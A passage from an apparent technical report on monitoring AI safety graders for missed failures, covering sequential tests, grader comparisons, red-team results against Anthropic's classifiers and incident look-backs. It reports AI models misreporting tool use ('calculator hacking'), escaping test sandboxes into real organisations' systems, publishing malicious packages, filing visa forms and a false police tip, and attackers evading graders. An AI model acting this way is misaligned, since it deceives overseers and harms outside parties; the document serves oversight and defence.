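Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, like MaxSPRT, tests an average over the whole monitoring period. Suppose the miss rate stays at its baseline for 50 weeks and then doubles. After s more weeks, the average is

- (50 + 2s) / (50 + s) times the baseline

The average reaches 1.5 times the baseline at s = 50. A developer who tolerates a 50% increase would therefore wait another 50 weeks for the average to reach the limit, even with a perfect count and no statistical uncertainty. If all kinds of miss had doubled, 5,000 additional failures would have got through by then. An attack that lasted only ten weeks would raise the average to 1.17 times the baseline and never trigger an alarm.

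The same effect caused part of the delay in the language-model experiment, where the harder questions began at step 200 but the running risk did not pass the limit until step 280. Zhang and colleagues chose a running average because they wanted to detect lasting declines. That is reasonable for deciding whether to retrain a model, but a running average is too slow when a grader is under attack.

Restarting the test at each known change avoids this delay, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With 12 restarts a year and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year could be as high as 46%. To keep that yearly chance at 5%, the developer could require each account to reach $240 instead of $20, but detecting a doubling would then take about seven weeks instead of four.

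To detect a change at an unknown time, the developer can open a new betting account every week and add up the balances. Older accounts may have lost nearly all their money in the weeks before the change, but an account opened just before it starts with a full dollar. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this method, called an e-detector, for data whose distribution is unknown.

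While the miss rate stays at its baseline, fair bets create no money on average, so the expected total can't exceed the number of dollars paid in. A developer who signals at $1,000 will therefore wait at least 1,000 weeks on average for a false alarm. The calculation takes one line:

- new total = (old total + 1) × 2ˣ × e⁻²

where x is the week's number of misses and 2 is the number expected. When misses double, the total typically grows by a factor of about 2.2 a week, so it takes about nine weeks to get from $1 to $1,000, whenever the change comes.

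Replacing "old total + 1" with "the larger of old total and 1" turns this into a CUSUM chart on a different scale. The earlier chart took about seven weeks to detect a doubling and had a similar false-alarm rate, so for plain counts the e-detector offers little improvement. But it also works when the developer cannot calculate or simulate how the data behave without a change. Shin and colleagues demonstrate it on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins in basketball games, which varied in average and spread between seasons. Assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points, they detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

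Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another option: start a separate test at every time step and raise an alarm when any test does. The guaranteed average time to a false alarm is then only 1/δ steps, where δ is each test's error probability. With weekly steps, a δ of 5% gives 20 weeks, so a developer who wants 1,000 weeks has to set δ at 0.1%.

### Monitors that need no new labels

Some monitors need no human labels after deployment. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors. They use old labelled data to choose a threshold for "probably a large error", then track the share of new items above it. The alarm rule is otherwise similar to Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

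The researchers tested the error predictors on four tabular datasets covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The predictors were poor at estimating the size of an error but still recognised 40% to 90% of the large ones. False alarms usually made up less than a quarter of the items they flagged, even after the researchers changed the mix of data, but reached 40% in some cases.

The limit on false alarms depends on the share of items the second model wrongly marks not rising after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues say this condition may not hold exactly, but they found only small violations in their tests. Violations could easily be larger with a grader. For example, if a security company becomes a customer and asks many legitimate questions about malware, the second model may mark far more clean conversations, and the monitor will raise an alarm even though no more failures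 are getting through.

The assumption also doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect a real increase. Suppose the second model wrongly marks 0.1% of clean conversations, or about 9,950 a week. If an attack adds 2,000 misses and the model recognises 5% of them, the number of marks rises by 100, or 1%. An ordinary change in traffic that raised the false-mark rate from 0.1% to 0.12% would add nearly 2,000 marks.

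*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the monitored model's own uncertainty in place of a separate error predictor. This is easier to set up, but it requires an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones after the data change. When Zhang and colleagues ran this monitor on gradually degraded images, it raised no alarm during the test, while both monitors that had some true labels did. The monitor would also raise no alarm if a grader confidently passed a new kind of failure.

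*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two betting accounts to identify what kind of change has occurred. The input account grows when new inputs are unusual compared with earlier ones. The error account grows when the model's errors are unusual, so it needs true labels. It also reweights the old data to allow for mild changes in the inputs. If only the input account grows, the change is probably harmless. If only the error account grows, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. If both grow, the inputs have changed too much for the reweighting to correct.

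On three datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled items, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. The gap was much smaller when the comparison used versions of both methods designed for changes at unknown times. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, WATCH looks for departures from the expected pattern and does not measure whether the average risk has risen above a limit.

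The amount of change in inputs is weak evidence of whether a grader is missing more failures. In one of Prinster and colleagues' tests, an ordinary change detector raised an alarm after a shift that had made the model's prediction ranges more reliable. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits, then distorted the images in several ways, and the distortion that looked mildest to people hurt the network's performance most. Dolin and colleagues recommend separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. They warn that tests for changed inputs usually assume a constant relationship between inputs and labels, an assumption nobody can check without new labels.

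The start of a school term could change millions of conversations without increasing the number of failures the grader misses. An attack that doubled the week's misses would add 100 conversations to 9,950,000, far too few for a general test of the inputs to detect.

Reviewers can still use an alarm from a label-free monitor to decide where to look. If conversations in one language or from one type of customer have changed, the developer can draw a larger random sample from them. A developer using a betting account can do this during monitoring and keep the limit on false alarms, provided that it sets the sample and the odds before anyone reads the new conversations.

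## Reading the data after a model, grader or attack changes

When a sequential test signals, the developer knows that reviewers are finding more missed failures, but not why. The grader may have got worse, the model may be producing more failures, or reviewers may have become better at recognising them. Each cause calls for a different response, and to tell them apart the developer has to compare cases that differ in only one respect.

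### Why the count can rise

The expected number of confirmed misses in a week is a product of five factors:

- misses found = T × f × m × s × v

T is the number of conversations, f is the share that are failures, and m is the share of failures that the grader doesn't flag. s is the share of those misses that enters the review sample, and v is the share of sampled misses that reviewers recognise. The top-scoring stratum in the running example contains 8% of all failures, so the formula gives 10,000,000 × 0.01% × 8% × 2.5% × 100%, or 2 misses a week.

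Doubling any one of the first four factors raises the count to 4. Traffic is the easiest to rule out. If reviewers read a fixed number of conversations each week instead of a fixed share, more traffic of the same kind has no effect on the count, because s falls as T rises. The other causes need comparisons of their own:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
| --- | --- |
| The model produces more failures | Responses of the old and new models to the same prompts |
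| Users make more harmful requests | Responses of one model to old and new prompts |
| The grader misses more | Labels from the old and new graders on the same stored conversations |
| Reviewers recognise more misses | Blind verdicts from today's reviewers on conversations from before the rise |
| The policy has become stricter | Verdicts on the same conversations under the old and new policies |

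The number of failures the grader catches is an early clue to why misses have risen. Suppose it normally catches 900 of 1,000 failures a week, and its misses double from 100 to 200. If the grader has become worse at detecting the same failures, it will catch 800. If there are twice as many failures, it will catch 1,800. If attackers have found something the grader can't detect, it will still catch about 900.

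For these comparisons, each logged conversation needs a record of the model, grader and policy versions, along with the grader's prompt and threshold. Each review needs a record of its date and the version of the reviewers' instructions. If a stricter policy took effect on 1 June and reviewers then applied it to a backlog from May, misses would appear to have risen in May, before the policy changed.

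According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest marks model launches and policy updates on its charts of policy violations. It labels each day's content under the policy in force that day. If staff confirm that the labelling model was biased, they correct the estimates for all the affected days so that fixing the bias doesn't create a false jump in the chart.

### Scoring the same conversations with two graders

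Suppose the developer plans to replace its grader with one that flags 30,000 conversations a week instead of 50,000. It runs both on a stored week of traffic:

| | Conversations | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by both | 28,000 | 840 |
| Flagged only by the old grader | 22,000 | 60 |
| Flagged only by the new grader | 2,000 | 20 |
| Flagged by neither | 9,948,000 | 80 |

The new grader misses 60 failures that the old one caught and catches 20 that the old one missed, so misses rise by 40. The 80 failures that neither grader flagged don't affect this difference. The developer can therefore measure the change in misses without reading any of the 9,948,000 conversations in the last row. If staff have already reviewed everything the old grader flagged, they have only 2,000 more to read, which takes about 67 hours.

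To calculate the new miss rate of 14%, the developer would still need to estimate those 80 failures by sampling. But the difference alone is enough to decide whether to switch graders.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends a similar check whenever a system changes. The check measures the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or refusing. In the example, the graders disagree on 24,000 conversations, or 0.24%. Staff can use these disagreements to decide which items to inspect, though a disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, since the new version may be right. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on two sets of requests, one that stays the same between updates and one fresh set.

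The fixed set can easily favour one grader. If it consists of the 900 failures that the old grader caught, the old grader will score 100% and the new one 93%, even if the new one catches more failures overall. A set of the old grader's confirmed misses has the opposite bias, because the old grader scores zero and any replacement looks like an improvement. Running both graders on a full week of traffic avoids both problems.

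### Changes that nobody announces

A vendor may change the model behind a grader without notice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error message, and the correct labels that would reveal the drop may take days or weeks to arrive.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge model or the system it rates has changed. It uses "anchors", a fixed set of items with human ratings, and the judge rates one of them again at regular intervals. The anchors and their human ratings never change, so if the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed. One betting account tracks this gap and another tracks the quality of new items. If the anchor account signals first, or soon after the other, the method attributes the change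 to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets, with 200 anchors and one anchor rating for every five items. Partway through, a newer and more lenient Gemini model replaced the original judge. The method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors and one rating for every 20 items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

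Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a judge that suddenly became harsher, the smaller set of anchors reacted so slowly that the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, but it never did so with the larger set.

A grader change is most likely to hide missed failures when it makes the grader more lenient. The grader then flags fewer conversations, so the product will look safer on any chart based on its labels. Li's monitor for falling quality could not have detected the change in this case, because the lenient judge gave higher scores, so only the anchors could reveal it.

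A developer would need different anchors from Li's, which were ordinary answers and summaries of varying quality. At 1 failure in 10,000 conversations, 200 random anchors would almost certainly contain no failures, so the anchors should include many known failures, especially borderline ones, and some harmless conversations to detect a rise in false alarms. Running the grader on 1,000 known failures every day would add 7,000 calls a week to the 10 million it already makes. But anchors, like seeds, cover only known kinds of failure.

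### Parallel running and staged release

Before a new grader replaces the old one, the developer can run both on live traffic, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Both score every conversation, but only the old grader's labels have any effect. This tests the new grader on current traffic and can expose practical faults, such as timeouts, that a test on stored conversations might miss.

It can't show how attackers will respond to the new grader, because they encounter only the old one. The developer should therefore keep the old grader running in the background for some weeks after the switch. In the example, the 22,000 conversations that only the old grader flags contain 60 failures, or 1 in 367. Reviewers need to read about 1,100 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

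Keeping the old grader also preserves the baseline. The rate of 1 miss in 1,244 applies to the top 1% of unflagged conversations by the old grader's scores. The top 1% by the new grader's scores is a different set with an unknown miss rate, so the sequential test would have no baseline for it. Until the developer has measured a new one, it can keep defining strata by the old scores and put conversations that only the old grader flagged in a separate stratum.

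The equivalent for a new model is a staged release, in which a small share of accounts gets the model first. The developer should choose these accounts at random, because volunteers may use the product differently. It can then compare misses on the two models over the same weeks, using the binomial test described earlier. Assigning whole accounts rather than single conversations prevents users from switching models by starting a new chat.

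Small rollout stages provide little evidence about rare misses, however many reviewers the developer hires. With 5% of the traffic, the new model's top-scoring stratum has 4,975 conversations a week, including about 4 misses. Reading all the conversations takes about 166 hours. If the new model doubled the number of misses, reviewers would find 8 a week on average, but 4 or fewer in about one week in ten. The developer can only learn more by waiting or by giving the model to more people.

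After a full release, the developer can temporarily increase sampling instead. Quadrupling reviews from 2,488 to 9,952 a week cuts the average time to detect a doubling of misses from 4.4 weeks to a little over one. Four weeks of this takes about 1,000 extra hours of reviewing. During those weeks, the developer must raise the test's expected count from 2 misses a week to 8, or the additional reviews will cause a false alarm.

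### Constitutional Classifiers++ and the meaning of a lower flag rate

Anthropic has published the results of one such shadow deployment of its "constitutional classifiers", graders that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version flagged 0.05% of production traffic in December 2025, compared with 0.38% in a published test of an earlier system.

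The lower flag rate is good for users, who see fewer refusals, but it doesn't show whether the new system catches as many failures. In a week of 10 million conversations, the earlier system would flag 38,000 and the new one 5,000. Suppose 1,000 of those conversations contain failures and the earlier system catches 900 of them. The new system's flag rate would be 0.05% whether it caught 900 failures and raised 4,100 false alarms or caught 500 and raised 4,500.

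The comparison with 0.38% also exaggerates the effect of the new design, because when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier system, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic. They compared that version with three newer designs. The first reads each response together with the user's request, the second adds a first screen that uses little compute, and the final system uses the model's internal activity for that screen.

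To test how easily people could get past each system, Anthropic paid outsiders to try. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Flag rate | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier design | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Reads request and response together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
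| Adds a cheap first screen | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The flag rate was a poor indicator of security. The final system flagged more traffic than the two before it and had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, while the earlier design flagged the most and had the most vulnerabilities.

These tests make it less likely that the new system achieved its low flag rate by letting attacks through, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests. The result also depends on who is attacking. No one in the paid programme found an attack on the third system that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal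 attacks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared several graders on about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier attacks. They set each grader's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Because every grader refused the same share of these chats, differences in how many attacks succeeded reflect how well the graders detect attacks. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best grader that relied only on the model's internal activity. Combining this grader with a separate language model worked better than either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two language models. A grader that uses internal activity is therefore a promising second grader for finding attacks that the first one misses.

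None of these tests measured misses in live traffic. To measure them, Anthropic would need people to review a random sample of what the system passed. The first screen sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared nearly all of it, and this traffic could serve as a high-risk stratum in the sample.

Cunningham and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even if the grader is perfect. A developer should therefore check after every change that the grader still scores all the traffic it is supposed to.

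### Separating the model from its users

People often try new things when a better model arrives, so their behavior changes along with the model. To isolate the model's effect, the developer can give the old and new models the same prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response from each and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5 graders checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers used the rates in these simulated conversations as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real traffic after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

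OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the forecasts were right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Those tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, were right in 7 of 13 (54%).

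Some forecasts were much worse. In "calculator hacking", a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been closer. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the rates would not change.

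Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to find the source of such errors. The model and prompts were the same as in production, so any difference in rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's responses to old and new prompts, which let them measure how much the change in users' requests mattered.

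A developer can use the same comparisons to investigate a rise in misses, provided the labels are reliable. If the new model fails more often than the old one on identical prompts, the new model accounts for at least part of the rise. If one model fails more often on this month's prompts than on last month's, users have changed what they ask for.

### Why an accurate forecast can hide misses

Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the forecasts and the real traffic. This is the right way to test a forecast, because a change of grader could otherwise look like a change in behaviour. For the same reason, when they compared GPT-5 with later models on OpenAI's usual tests, they used GPT-5 results recalculated to allow for changes in the graders.

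But using one grader on both sides hides its misses. Ignoring false alarms:

- measured forecast = (1 − miss rate) × true forecast
- measured outcome = (1 − miss rate) × true outcome

If the grader misses the same share of failures in simulated and real responses, the effect cancels when researchers compare the forecast and measured rates by dividing one by the other. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times per 100,000 responses and the grader misses 90% of cases. The forecast and the measured outcome will both be 10 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect. If the grader never recognises some kind of failure, both figures for that kind will be zero. Only human review of unflagged responses, simulated or real, would reveal the misses.

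The study's search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar weakness. An automated audit found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers calculated that this would rule out new kinds occurring more than about once in 35,000 responses, but only if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, in an earlier model. OpenAI also says its method cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends continuing with red-teaming.

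Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation without access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and checked the results against OpenAI's production data. For the GPT-5 models, the estimates were off by a factor of less than 3 on average. Errors were far larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. An auditor could therefore use such data to check a developer's claims about ordinary chat, but not about agents.

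This study also used the same grader on both sides of the comparison. In a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies, an OpenAI model judged all the responses, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". They got almost the same ranking with a second judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model, so it might have favored the same kinds of responses.

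### Normal variation and alarm thresholds

The OpenAI study also shows how much failure rates vary when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category, but the change between deployments was larger for the categories that varied most.

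OpenAI changed its system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, which explains part of this variation. Chance must also have contributed, because the GPT-5.2 data included about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, and a misbehaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a failure rate stays constant between releases.

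This affects alarm thresholds. Suppose the underlying failure rate typically varies by a proportion k from week to week. If a developer expects n cases in a week, the variance of the count is

- n + (k × n)²

The first term is the Poisson variation that the earlier tests allow for. With k at 30%, the second term raises the standard deviation only from 1.4 to 1.5 for a count of 2 confirmed misses, but from 30 to 272 for 900 caught failures. An alarm set three Poisson standard deviations above normal, at 990 caught failures, would go off in more than a third of weeks.

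Small counts can also mislead if the variation lasts for months. If a new school year raised the number of failures by half and the grader missed the same share as before, MaxSPRT would almost certainly signal within 50 weeks. The signal would correctly indicate that more failures were getting through, but neither the grader nor the latest release would be to blame.

A developer could therefore use two thresholds. If confirmed misses rise above the Poisson limit, that is enough to start an investigation. Before blaming a release, the developer should also check that the rise is larger than the usual variation between weeks without a release. If the release is staged, comparing the groups with and without it over the same period is better still, because a seasonal change affects both.

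### Attacks from a few accounts

Attacks cause the most extreme variation because misses arrive in bursts from a few accounts. Suppose ten accounts discover a gap in the grader and each exploits it 40 times in a week. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations has a 33% chance of including any of these 400 misses. If the method spreads and 20,000 conversations use it the following week, a sample of the same size will include about 20. Reviewers may therefore find nothing for weeks and then many misses at once.

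Sampling accounts instead of conversations lets reviewers see what a user is trying to do, which helps when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. But it covers fewer users for the same effort. If reviewers draw 2,000 accounts, with busier accounts more likely to be chosen, and read five conversations from each, the chance of including at least one of the ten attackers falls from 33% to about 8%.

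Conversations from one account also tend to resemble each other, so each additional one provides less information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

- design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of conversations read per account, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on conversations from the same account. If b is 5 and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, and 10,000 reviews give about as much information as 2,400 independent ones.

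A good compromise is to sample single conversations and read the rest of an account's traffic whenever a miss turns up. In the example, finding one of the 400 misses would lead reviewers to another 39. The weighted estimate of total misses should exclude these, because reviewers did not select them at random. The developer should also track how many accounts have a confirmed miss, so that one busy attacker isn't mistaken for a general decline in the grader's accuracy.

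An account's history can make the search more efficient. Someone looking for a gap in the grader will probably be flagged several times before finding one. Suppose that accounts with a recent flag produce 400,000 of the week's unflagged conversations, and that these include 320 of the 400 attacker conversations that the grader missed. Reviewers would need to read about 3,750 conversations from these accounts for a 95% chance of finding a miss, compared with about 75,000 drawn from all unflagged traffic. Attackers can avoid this by opening new accounts, so reviewers still need to sample some of the remaining traffic.

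### Grouping similar conversations

Attackers who share a method often produce similar conversations, even from different accounts. Software can convert each unflagged conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content, then group conversations with similar numbers. Reviewers read a few conversations from each group, giving priority to groups that are new or growing quickly.

Suppose the software forms 5,000 groups and reviewers read two conversations from each, again 10,000 in total. If the 400 misses form their own group, reviewers are certain to read two of them. If the misses fall in a group of 2,000, the chance of reading at least one is 36%, about the same as with random sampling. In a group of 20,000, it is only 4%. The method therefore works less well the more an attack resembles ordinary traffic. It also over-represents small groups, so any estimate of total misses must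 be weighted by group size.

### Scan statistics

Once the developer has collected confirmed misses, it can look for types that have become more common since a change. Testing hundreds of types separately would produce many false alarms, as with the disproportionality ratios described earlier. Drug safety analysts address this problem with the tree-based scan statistic, or TreeScan. Martin Kulldorff, the statistician who also developed MaxSPRT, proposed it in 2003.

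TreeScan arranges outcomes in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, for example, paralytic ileus, a failure of the bowel to move food along, belongs to the branch of digestive diseases. TreeScan tests every branch, from single diagnoses to broad groups, and adjusts for the number of tests.

A developer could build a similar tree of failure types. Suppose it has 200 confirmed misses, of which 60 occurred under a new grader. One branch, help with computer crime, has 30 misses, 18 of them under the new grader. Write C and X for the new and total misses in the whole tree, and c and x for those on one branch. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives a formula that amounts to scoring each branch as follows:

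- score = c × ln(c/x) + (C − c) × ln((C − c)/(X − x)) − C × ln(C/X)

The score counts only if the new grader accounts for a larger share of misses on the branch than elsewhere. Here it accounts for 60% on the branch and 25% elsewhere, and the score is 4.3. If the branch consists of three narrower types, each with 6 of its 10 misses under the new grader, each type alone would score only 1.2. A developer who tested the types separately might therefore overlook the pattern.

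To decide whether a score of 4.3 is high enough to be a signal, the analyst creates thousands of random datasets in which the new grader makes no difference and records the highest score in each dataset's tree. The branch is a signal if fewer than 5% of these scores reach 4.3. Using the highest score from the whole tree corrects for testing many branches.

*Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* (Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues, 2024) evaluates versions of the method that search over time as well as across the tree. These would suit bursts of misses after a release. *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data* adapts the method to trees in which many types have no cases, which would be common when misses are rare.

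TreeScan can't correct for a misleading comparison. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, notes that it is as open to confounding as other signal-detection methods. If reviewers began to read more conversations about computer security when the new grader arrived, they would find more misses in that branch even if the grader were no worse. A single attacker could have the same effect, so counting each account only once per type is safer.

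### Information from outside

Some attacks are too rare or too well disguised for any of these methods to find. Developers can learn about such attacks from security researchers, other AI companies, law enforcement and forums where attackers exchange techniques. This threat intelligence doesn't depend on what the developer's own grader or reviewers can recognise.

When a developer hears of a new attack method, it can test the current grader on examples in a closed environment. This takes hours, while sampling might take weeks. If the grader misses the examples, the developer can search its logs for people who have used the method. The absence of reports about new methods is weak evidence of safety, because attackers have good reason to keep their best methods private.

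## What follows a confirmed miss

A confirmed miss is seldom the only one of its kind, because a grader that misses one failure will usually miss similar ones. The developer has to limit the harm, find the other cases and repair the grader. Suppose reviewers have confirmed that the grader missed the failure in the earlier example, where a coding agent deleted a folder of photographs that the customer had told it to leave alone.

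### Preserving the record, rating severity and containing the harm

Staff should first preserve the evidence by copying the conversation, the tool logs and the grader's original score, and by suspending automatic deletion of any logs that a later search might need. Suspending deletion for a narrow set of logs, such as those from agent runs that deleted files, intrudes less on users' privacy than suspending it for all traffic.

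The developer should also keep the versions of the agent and the grader that were running at the time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a workshop in May 2026, notes that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI outputs vary. An engineer who has only the customer's prompt might rerun the agent ten times without seeing it delete anything.

Next, staff rate the miss by the harm it did and the harm it could do if it happened again. The customer may have had a backup of her photographs, but the same failure on a hospital's server could be serious. The rating should also reflect whether the failure is still happening and whether someone is causing it on purpose.

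Ratings matter because a large developer may have far more cases than it can investigate fully. Axios reported, according to Mother Jones, that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, most of which caused no known harm.

The developer can contain the problem before it understands the cause. One way is to make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, which would work even when the grader fails. Another is to lower the grader's threshold. If the customer's conversation scored 0.31 against a threshold of 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 would have caught it. But this could take much more work. If the lower threshold raised the number of flags from 50,000 to 150,000 a week, reading the additional 100,000 conversations would take about 3,300 hours.

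Temporary restrictions need a condition for lifting them. After its models submitted forms to real websites during tests, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. According to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, the company will keep this restriction until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

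### Searching past logs and estimating exposure

In a look-back, the developer searches old logs for more cases of the same kind. Suppose it has 12 weeks of logs, with 400,000 runs in which the agent deleted something. A search program picks out 2,000 in which the user had mentioned the deleted file or folder by name. Reviewers read all of these and confirm 240 misses.

The program will have overlooked some cases, so reviewers also read a random sample of 3,000 from the other 398,000 runs. They find 2 misses, each of which stands for about 133 runs. That implies about 265 misses beyond the 240 that the search found, for a total of 505, so the search found fewer than half. The sample is also consistent with up to 840 further misses.

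The developer estimates how many people were affected by counting customers. If the 240 confirmed misses involved 200 customers and the rest follow the same pattern, the 505 misses involved about 420. If the agent had been in use for 20 weeks but logs survive for only 12, the estimate rises to about 700, assuming usage and failure rates were steady.

When an agent can affect outsiders, they should be counted along with customers. During a security test in 2026, an Anthropic model published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed and ran it.

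Anthropic discovered that incident by reviewing past test runs. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own security tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems among 141,006 test runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

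In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the first search had not covered. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

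Finding four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search works. The four were not a random sample of all such incidents, because the people who designed the search already knew about them. Even if they had been, a search that found all four could still miss up to 53% of the rest. A better check would be to read a random sample of the transcripts that the software and Claude had cleared.

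The result of a look-back also depends on how severe a case must be to count. When Anthropic later looked for milder incidents, it found more, including a false tip to the police and applications for American visas.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Several of the year's incidents came to light months after they happened:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | How it found it |
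| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: fourth breach | January | August | By September | Transcripts missing from the first search |
| Anthropic: first three breaches | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI: access to Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | September | Not reported |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Wider transcript search |
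| Anthropic: 20 visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | Wider transcript search |

The Medicare notice came 84 days after the event, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company. The police tip took 72 days to find and another 9 to report. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

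The visa forms are harder to date. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean they went unnoticed for more than a year. HuffPost Greece places all 20 in 2026, which fits the other accounts better. In that case, the form from May went unnoticed for about four months and the other 19 for one to two months.

None of these cases is known to involve a grader's miss. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for the security tests to measure what the models could do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The press accounts of the Medicare access, the police tip and the visa forms do not establish whether a monitor checked and passed those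 runs. The cases are evidence of gaps in coverage and slow discovery, but they cannot be used to estimate a miss rate.

These cases suggest that developers cannot count on victims to notice. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam.

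*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes the time a developer takes to detect an incident from the time it takes to notify people. Developers should record the two separately because they have different remedies. More sampling shortens detection time, while preparing contacts and deciding clearly who may send a notice shorten notification time. Detection time usually affects the number of failures more than notification time does. An attack that causes 2,000 misses a week would cause about 20,600 in 72 days.

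### Finding the cause

Before changing the grader, engineers should find out why it passed the conversation. They can test the likely causes one at a time:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Likely repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gap | The grader's prompt omits or blurs the rule that the reviewers applied | Rewrite the rule and the prompt |
| Threshold | The score was just below the threshold | Lower the threshold, at the cost of more false alarms |
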